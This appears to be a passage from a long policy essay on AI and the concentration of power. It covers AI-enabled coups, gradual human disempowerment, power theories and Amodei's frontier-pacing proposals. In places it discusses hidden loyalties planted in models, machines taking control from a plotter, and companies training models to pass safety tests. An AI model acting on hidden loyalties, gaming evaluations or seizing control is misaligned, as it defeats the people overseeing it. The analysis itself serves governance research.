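Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case of officers who think alike. A thousand automated vehicles running the same model may all make the same choice, and so offer about as much protection against a coup as one officer. Uniformity could also make a country safer, because a model that refused unlawful orders 99% of the time might stop more coups than a human army would, provided the plotter had not trained it.

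### Safeguards against a coup

Most of the proposed safeguards limit what any one person can do with a powerful model. AI companies would monitor how their own staff use the strongest systems and restrict access to "helpful-only" versions, which follow any instruction. They would publish the rules their models follow, and inspectors would look for hidden loyalties. Military AI would refuse to attack civilians and would need several people's approval for extreme actions. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models can't affect every system.

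80,000 Hours wants companies to share powerful AI with several outside bodies, but warns that wide access is risky because a model that can help a parliament resist a coup may also help a terrorist build a weapon.

It is also hard to define an unlawful order in advance. If a president sends troops into a city during a disputed election, half the country may call it a coup and the other half a defence of the constitution. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the machines should wait for a court to rule, and which court. Whoever writes that rule will have some of the power the safeguard is supposed to disperse.

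The plotter also takes a risk, because he must rely on machines after getting rid of the people who could have watched them. If the machines' goals differ from his, he may lose the country to them. The scenario therefore assumes that developers have learned to make AI obedient, which many safety researchers doubt they can do reliably.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Its lead author, Jan Kulveit, is the Prague researcher who told Ngo not to count on willpower.

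Kulveit and colleagues begin their paper by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. They think these systems' dependence on people matters more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies supply the coffee people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. Cultures also depend on people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out.

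AI that outperforms people would weaken all these ties. A company that insists on human managers would lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human officials would fall behind its rivals. This is a coordination failure like those Alexander described. There might be little warning, because in one of the paper's simplified models, wages rise while people still do the tasks machines cannot, then collapse before machines can do everything.

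The paper's example from culture is the moody and sometimes hostile personality, calling itself Sydney, that Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show early in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and later models were trained on the resulting text. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney was an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

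Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters used the state to protect themselves from the market, they would only move the problem from the market to the state. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on its citizens for money, and they would depend on it for theirs. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying to weaken the arrangement.

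In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but decide very little. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence within modern states. In the worst outcome, machines make more profitable use of land and energy, and people can no longer afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence, for instance by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because anyone who evades a burdensome limit gains an advantage. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

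### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine concentrate on the incentives of governments and companies. They adapt the idea of the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals have corrupt governments and poor citizens. A ruler funded by oil needs engineers and guards, but gains little from educating most children. They fear that AI could put every government in that position. Companies would stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior ones with AI, until the people in charge no longer had a financial reason to care about anyone else.

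Suppose a completely selfish government collects 80 a year in taxes on wages. If it spends 10 on schools, wages rise by a quarter and it collects another 20, for a profit of 10. After machines take over most work, taxes on wages bring in only 8. The schools still cost 10 but now add only 2, so the government loses 8 by running them and has a reason to close them, though its motives haven't changed.

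Drago and Laine want technical protections against AI disasters that don't require handing control to a few people. They also want to build AI tools that make individuals more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions while citizens still have leverage. The tools may not help for long, since an employer will prefer an AI system to a worker with a good tool as soon as the system costs less.

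### Who would end up with power

The three works agree that people lose influence when others stop needing them, but they expect different winners.

| Work | How most people lose influence | Who has power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | A few people seize control with obedient AI | One person or a small group |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies no longer need their work | Those who control the state, AI and other capital |
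| Kulveit and colleagues | Economies, states and cultures all stop depending on them | Possibly no human at all |

This affects the choice of remedy. Stopping a coup by an AI company would take a very powerful government, and Drago and Laine fear a powerful government that no longer needs its citizens. Breaking up the leading companies would make a coup by insiders harder, but might speed up the competition that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

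Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect even the rich. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats' decline was slow, and the House of Lords could still veto most legislation until 1911. An elite that kept power for that long after the economy changed might use the time to secure its position, especially if it had an automated police force.

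### Defining extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs tried to define exactly what this kind of research should prevent. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI helps one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

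They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies are very powerful, but they don't meet the definition, because they have not severely disempowered most people and because governments could still break them up.

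The definition also leaves out a world in which no person or group is in charge, the outcome that most distinguishes *Gradual Disempowerment*. Stead and Hobbs say that AI-derived power causes harm only when someone exercises it in a way that disempowers others. Pettit would disagree, since in his view people who live at the mercy of a kind ruler are already dominated. The definition is also of little use as a warning, because it requires that nobody can reverse the new order, and by the time a case clearly met that requirement it would be too late to act. It is more useful for sorting scenarios by how far each has progressed.

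Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War a "warning shot". Anthropic acted like the officer in the earlier example who refuses an order, but on behalf of every copy of Claude. The government then threatened its business. People worried about autocrats will be glad that a supplier could refuse, but the refusal also meant that a private company was setting limits on a national army, as those worried about AI companies will notice.

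### The power companies already have

Critics can fairly complain that research on coups concentrates on a future emergency and pays less attention to the present. Microsoft defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 with a job offer, without needing a coup. Companies can also lobby against a law, or change how an assistant with hundreds of millions of users describes that law.

Researchers in AI ethics have proposed a way to measure this kind of power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose tracking the power of groups such as technology companies over time, as other indices track development or democracy. They draw on theories of power by Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes, and would record the resources behind an actor's power, the means of using it, its scope and its degree. They have not yet built the index, and recommend deciding what it should include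 through repeated consultation with experts and other people affected.

Kim and colleagues recognize that measuring power with a single number, which Dahl distrusted, is a common mistake, and they want their index to have several dimensions. But combining them into a composite index still requires weighing them against one another, such as deciding how Nvidia's hold over its customers compares with a government's power to stop Nvidia from exporting chips. Kim and colleagues also limit the index to power that actors exercise, so it could miss the power of a company that has never needed to carry out a threat.

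Stead and Hobbs accept that repression and inequality already do severe harm, but reply that few organisations work on the extreme risks. That is a reasonable way to choose a subject, but present power is still relevant to those risks. Anyone who staged a coup would begin with the contracts, chips and access they already had, so a researcher who wants to know which company could stage one has to study those first.

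*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on constitutional law. It treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that each of the four check the others, without claiming that these systems are conscious or are legal persons. The idea suits the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where nobody may be directing the whole process. It is less helpful when a bank's software refuses someone a loan, because the bank chose the software and should answer for it. The plan also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little to people whose courts and parliaments are already weak.

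### Social theory and historical evidence

The central idea of this work dates back at least to the sixteenth century, when the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him and falls when they stop serving him. Kulveit and colleagues draw on later scholars, including Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes and military service. The new question is what happens to these theories if rulers no longer need anyone's service.

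In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such borrowing is superficial. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a collapse. He says that both describe a society sliding towards disaster while its members look on. In the feedback loops they describe, each change makes the next one worse, and there is little resistance. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide people into a bloc whose livelihoods depend on it and another that has lost work or freedom because of it.

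The votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička's view. He also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* already contains part of an answer. It accepts that people may resist, but argues that automated surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it grows. It also warns that countries that hold back could end up weaker than those that don't. The machine-breakers Jedlička cites did not stop the machines. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but they could do so because studios still needed scripts from people. Past resistance is therefore good evidence that people will fight, but weaker evidence that they'll win once employers can manage without them.

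The historical evidence for the theories is also thin. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has seen a society that did not depend on human work, so they have to argue from partial comparisons. Oil states are the closest comparison, and scholars disagree about them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did start to protect dictators after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one incentive, though Norway still needs its people for almost everything else.

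Rulers have also sometimes mistreated the people they depended on. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and used violence to make them work. Kulveit and colleagues say that states provided mass schooling because they needed their citizens. But Agustina Paglayan (2022), one of the scholars they cite for this, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Being needed gives people some leverage, but they can use it only if they can organise, leave or refuse.

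People who are not needed sometimes do well, too. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may not survive once governments can ignore everybody. That is possible, but it is an additional claim, and the evidence for it from oil states is disputed.

### How much of Wolfendale's demand this meets

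Wolfendale wanted an account of how to fight power, win it and resist its corrupting influences. The new work is strongest on a prior question, why people obey at all, which Turner's formula for power left out. Davidson and his co-authors start with people who might refuse to obey and work out what a ruler gains by replacing them with AI.

They also clearly improve on Alexander's hope for a benevolent Gardener as a response to corruption. Requiring several people's approval and inspecting models for hidden loyalties can restrain someone whatever their intentions, and these safeguards would apply to the heads of AI companies with ties to effective altruism as much as to generals. But they are designed to stop someone from seizing power, and would do less about the slow change that Ngo described in himself.

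The work is weakest on how to overcome political resistance. Most of the safeguards require company or government leaders to accept limits on themselves, and the people most likely to abuse power have the most reason to refuse. Neither *AI-Enabled Coups* nor *Gradual Disempowerment* gives much guidance on how to force them to accept those limits.

If people have power because others need their work, as the theory holds, AI researchers have more leverage now than they will once AI systems can do their jobs. A few hundred of them could refuse to build stronger models until their employer let outsiders inspect for secret loyalties. The pledge suggested in response to Ngo, which takes effect once enough colleagues have signed, would suit this purpose, but only while the company still needs the people who sign.

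## Does AI governance work need a theory of power?

A pledge like that depends on a small theory of power, namely that an employer gives way to people it cannot replace. Anyone who drafts an AI law or designs an inspection agency also has to assume a reason why others will go along with it. The theory of power that Wolfendale asked for would make such assumptions explicit. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether they need such a theory.

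Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI before he joined DeepMind, set out the field's aims in *AI Governance* (2018). He wanted researchers to study what AI will be able to do, how companies, governments and the public will compete or cooperate over it, and which institutions people would choose if they could agree. In a later overview he described good governance as effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptable. But a researcher can know which agency would be ideal without knowing how to get it from existing governments and companies.

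### The case for a theory of power

A proposal fails if the people who must obey it can refuse. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but their staff could leave for Microsoft. A law is harder to refuse than a board's decision, though a company may still find it cheaper to break the law than comply.

Suppose skipping a compulsory safety test would earn a developer an extra $500 million, and the fine for skipping it is $1 billion. A company that cares only about money will take the test if it puts its chance of paying the fine above 50%. To collect, the regulator must notice the offence, officials must decide to act, and the courts must uphold the fine. If the probabilities are 80%, 50% and 70%, the chance of paying is

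0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28%

and the company skips the test. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 35%. If officials acted 90% of the time, it would be just over 50% and the company would comply. Whoever designs this rule should therefore ask why officials might hold back. They may hope for jobs at the company, or report to a minister who wants it to grow.

New authority also needs checks, because an agency that can stop a company from training a model can use the same power to punish a company for its politics. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *Power and AI* that good results alone don't justify the power people exercise through AI. It also matters how they use it and whether they have the authority to. Even if a social media company removed incitement to violence accurately, Lazar would still ask whether users can learn why their posts vanished,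 and what entitles the company to set limits on speech for hundreds of millions of people. His framework is mainly about legitimacy, so it helps us judge an agency but not predict whether the agency will survive a dispute with a rich company.

### Ngo's "third wave"

In the talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) argued that effective altruists and AI safety advocates now need to understand politics on a much larger scale. He divides their history into a wave of ideas up to about 2013, a wave of founding organisations and raising money, and a present wave in which their actions affect whole countries. When a start-up fails, most of the loss falls on its backers, but a bad AI law can do as much harm as a good one does good. Ngo cites environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for blocking nuclear power and so making climate change worse.

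Ngo then offered a model of the present in which technology lets talented individuals affect far more people than before, while bureaucracy keeps growing. People who fear what individuals can do tend to see AI risk as anarchy, with terrorists building biological weapons, and they want central control. People who fear bureaucracy tend to see AI risk as a concentration of power, and they want AI spread widely. Each side's remedy makes the other side's danger worse. Ngo compared the task to writing the US Constitution, whose framers wanted to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He said that an agency with a simple veto over AI releases would not be enough, because both sides have to trust the checks on it.

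Ngo also thought that people with this much influence need virtue, since politics has few clear rules. A commenter replied that "be virtuous" gives no guidance until someone specifies which virtues, and that environmentalists had lacked specific virtues. Another commenter blamed climate change on the companies that sold coal, oil and gas, not on environmentalists. He also rejected the idea that the community is on the same team as the rest of humanity. He wrote that the community might one day have to restrict open models to keep people alive, so it should prepare to win power struggles.

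The sharpest exchange was about Elon Musk, whom Ngo had presented as a champion of decentralisation. A reader replied that Musk and other technology magnates gain most from centralised AI. Ngo conceded that he should have separated a group's platform from its real motives, and guessed that Musk would choose power over his principles if the two conflicted. That was a large concession in a talk about how to think about power, since working out who would gain from a stated principle is one of the first things a theory of power should help with. But whatever Musk wants, the two remedies still conflict for anyone who wants to prevent both bioweapons and dictatorship.

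### The case against

Grand theories of politics have a poor record of prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ones, and simple rules that extended past trends beat most experts of either kind.

Ngo's talk contains an example of what can go wrong. He said that American growth had far outpaced European growth for twenty years, and put this down to Europe's heavier regulation. By one reader's figures, the American economy grew about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the European Union's about 35%. But the American population grew about 20% and the European one about 5%. If the American population had also grown only 5%, with the same output per person, its economy would have grown by

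1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 − 1 ≈ 36%

which is almost exactly the European figure. Ngo had told his audience not to believe his model and invited them to improve on it, which is the right way to offer one. An advocate who took it as settled would have gone to Brussels with a bad argument.

A second objection is that much useful work does not depend on any view of politics. A strict regulator, a lax one, and a company that regulates itself would all benefit from a better test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, and from stronger protection against the theft of model weights. Researchers who spend a year debating the nature of the state will have less time for this work.

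Local knowledge may also matter more than theory. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that fishers and farmers had often solved coordination failures with rules no outsider would have designed. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The Democratic organiser who watched Carrick Flynn lose in Oregon understood that race better than people with general ideas about elections. But Ostrom also drew modest generalisations about power from the successful cases, which tended to include monitoring and penalties that rose with repeated offences.

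The most worrying objection is moral, because someone who believes that politics is a struggle can excuse seeking power by saying that opponents would otherwise get it. The commenter who wanted to be ready to win power struggles may be right about open models, but nearly every faction could make the same argument for its own cause. A theory of conflict can also lead people to see critics as enemies. If safety advocates treat every critic of a bill as a hired lobbyist, they will lose the critics who found a real mistake in it.

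Still, people who avoid theory keep their assumptions but stop examining them. Effective altruists who accepted Sam Bankman-Fried's money implicitly assumed that a donor who shared their values did not need much watching, which is itself a theory of power. The objections to theory are much weaker against modest theories that could turn out to be wrong in a particular case than against a single theory that explains everything.

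### Five limited theories

Political scientists and economists have several such theories, and each suits a different problem.

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how free riding weakens large groups. A few companies with a great deal at stake organise far more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake. His theory helps predict who will organise to influence a rule.

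In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis studied the people and bodies that must agree before a law can change. The more of them there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes can pass. An advocate can use this to work out which version of a bill could become law, and how hard it would be to repeal.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler claimed that industries generally get the regulation they want, and that it mostly serves them. Established firms particularly like rules that keep newcomers out. This is the classic account of capture, in which a body meant to check an interest comes to serve it, and it raises the question of whom an AI agency would serve ten years after its founding. Stigler overstated the case. Carmakers, for example, spent years fighting limits on exhaust fumes.

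Selectorate theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues. It holds that leaders stay in office by satisfying a winning coalition, the supporters they cannot do without. A leader who needs only a few supporters can reward them with private favours, while one who needs millions has to provide things that benefit nearly everyone, such as safety. The theory is relevant to whether a leader will want a rule enforced.

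Theories of delegation start from the problem that an agency knows more about its work than the legislature that created it. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) compared two ways of supervising an agency. Legislators can inspect it themselves ("police patrols") or set up procedures that let people complain when it fails them ("fire alarms"). Someone designing an AI regulator can likewise ask who would notice if the agency stopped doing its job.

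An analyst who uses several theories can pick whichever one suits the conclusion she already favours. Olson's theory suggests that technology companies should usually beat the general public, yet voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure in November 2026. An analyst can reply that noise and electricity bills gave each neighbour a large personal stake. That may be true, but she should have said so before the vote. If she writes down beforehand who will oppose a bill and which clause they will attack, it is harder for her to explain away a wrong prediction.

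### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 are a good case to apply these theories to, because they would create a great deal of new authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*, a two-part newsletter.

Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. When a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The government could block the training of a model whose safety had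 not kept up with its abilities. Parekh notes that this power comes close to a licence to train, and calls it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

Amodei also has a theory of power, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he says, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to make it work, which pushes others to race too. The tactic also works only for practices that help with hiring, and few engineers choose an employer because it will make them wait 90 days. Amodei seems to accept this limit, since he now wants Congress to act and writes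 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Who would gain?

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that they do not work for the many small custom models businesses use. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% at a start-up that earns $50 million. The argument resembles Stigler's theory that established firms use regulation to limit competition.

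Safety advocates answer, according to VandeHei and Allen, that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This is a good reason to regulate some small models, but it strengthens Sacks's point about cost. A better answer is that the rules, as Parekh describes them, apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up adapting a small model for a bank would pay nothing. Supporters can't fully rely on both answers. A law that covers only frontier companies won't reach the small downloadable models that worry them, and extending it to those models would give Sacks's objection merit.

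Whether the plan protects Anthropic from its closest rivals depends on which models must wait 90 days. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead. If the rule covers only a model that beats every other company's, Anthropic waits while a rival whose model merely catches up does not, and most of the lead could disappear. If the rule covers any model that greatly improves on its own company's last one, everyone waits and the order stays the same. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so lobbyists will have good reason to fight over the wording.

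Other parts of the plan count against the charge. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for a single weak federal standard and protection from lawsuits. But Amodei's positions on state law and liability are only opening proposals, and Anthropic could drop either in negotiations, so what its lobbyists defend in private will be better evidence than the essay.

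*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. People outside the political right also suspect the company's motives. After Amodei's first essay in September, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) called Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Sacks uses this suspicion to argue for fewer rules, while these critics want somebody else to write the rules. The critics' remedy is more sensible, because it can take years to tell a law captured by a company from one the company merely likes.

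### Who could block it?

A federal law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could push a bill through Congress but that the White House may not welcome it. Even with the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators to reach the two-thirds majority required there to override a veto.

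Tsebelis's approach shows how much one veto player can shape a bill. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, present federal AI law is at 1, most Democrats want 8, and the president prefers 2. He will accept any law at least as close to his preference as the present one, which means anything from 1 to 3, so the strictest law Congress can get is 3. If a serious accident moved his preference up two points to 4, he would accept anything up to 7, and the strictest possible law would rise by four points.

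In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the need to survive a veto will lead Congress to settle for light rules. Advocates who want stricter rules could turn to the states, which can act unless Congress preempts their laws. Parekh says that Amodei intends his principles to apply to state and foreign laws too.

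Olson's question is who will lobby. In September Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use for research, which would have directly reduced demand for chips. He now prefers to limit what models may do without matching safeguards, and Parekh points out that this doesn't threaten chip sales in the same way. That removes one reason for the chipmaker Nvidia to fight the law, but Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, which gives Nvidia another. Nearly everyone would gain from avoiding a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would gain enough to spend months lobbying for an inspection rule, so supporters will probably need allies again.

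Sacks had a simpler suggestion in September. By Saunders's account, he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they needed no one's permission. Anthropic has slowed down somewhat. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days.

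Anthropic is willing to wait two weeks on its own, and its chief executive says he would accept two or three months if the law bound everyone. The difference is a rough measure of the coordination failure. Anthropic could still have waited longer than 14 days, though nobody outside the company can tell how much longer.

### Who would enforce it, and who would check them?

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. The leading companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Amodei's plan is stronger because it would give a public agency a veto.

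He compares the outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Karpf was objecting to Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with evaluators, and a power to block training would largely answer his objection. But officials may not use even strong powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen weaknesses and failed to act forcefully enough.

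The waiting period would be especially hard to police. Under Anthropic's version, staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, but not to improve later models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and became part of ChatGPT, which suggests that one kind of work easily turns into the other. An evaluator would have to judge the purpose of thousands of experiments from descriptions given by the people who wanted to continue.

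Selectorate theory raises a different worry, that a president could use permission to train a model to reward friendly companies and punish hostile ones. Permission would be an ideal favour because it could be worth billions to a company and would cost the treasury nothing. Pete Hegseth had already used a label meant for security risks against Anthropic in a dispute over military contracts. A law that let the president's appointees block training at their discretion would give future officials a much stronger way to punish a company. Parekh reports that Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

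Even an honest agency would need a process for appealing its decisions. Suppose companies submit 20 models in a year and 2 are dangerous. The agency's tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so half its refusals would be mistakes. Companies should get written reasons, a deadline, and an appeal to judges who are allowed to see secret evidence.

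Appeals also bias an agency toward approval. A company will contest almost every refusal, but nobody has a comparable reason to contest an approval, so an agency worn down by appeals will learn to approve. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms could correct this. Evaluators inside the companies could have the right to challenge an approval, and the law could protect employees who report that a test was rigged. If states keep their own rules and injured people can still sue, both can act when the federal agency does not. The provisions that weaken the capture charge against Amodei would also help to check the agency that regulates his company.

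Lazar's questions are useful here too. A few executives now decide how fast to build systems that may affect everyone. A public agency would have a better claim to decide, because voters can replace the politicians who direct it. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. One way to do that would be for Congress to adopt Amodei's plan with changes he dislikes.

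### Which tasks need the analysis?

A hypothetical funder can pay for one of two projects. The scores are invented, and the capture column is for the case where companies come to control the regulator.

| Project | Value if the regulator is fair | Value under capture |
|---|---|---|
| A better test for weapons knowledge | 4 | 3 |
| A campaign for an agency that can block training | 10 | −5 |

The test is worth about the same either way. The agency is worth more than anything else if it is fair, and does harm under capture, because a captured agency might block rivals and reassure the public about unsafe models. If *p* is the chance that the regulator is fair, the campaign is the better choice when

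10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A funder who pays for the test can manage without a firm opinion on capture. One who pays for the campaign needs to know whether the chance is nearer 40% or 80%, and has to study how similar agencies have turned out.

Researchers can do much technical work without settling how states work, such as measuring what models can do, protecting weights from thieves, looking for flaws in safeguards and agreeing on a common format for incident reports. That changes for some of this work once a law depends on it. When a test decides whether a company may release a product worth billions, the company will want to train its model to pass and choose a friendly tester, so whoever writes the test has to know who selects and pays the testers.

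Licensing, company boards, international agreements and bargains over state laws need an analysis of power from the start, because each requires somebody to accept a loss. For Amodei's plan, the drafters could use a few pages to name the senators whose votes a bill needs, the officials who would lose their jobs for enforcing it too strictly or too weakly, and the court that would hear an appeal. If they cannot name one of these, that part of the plan still needs work.
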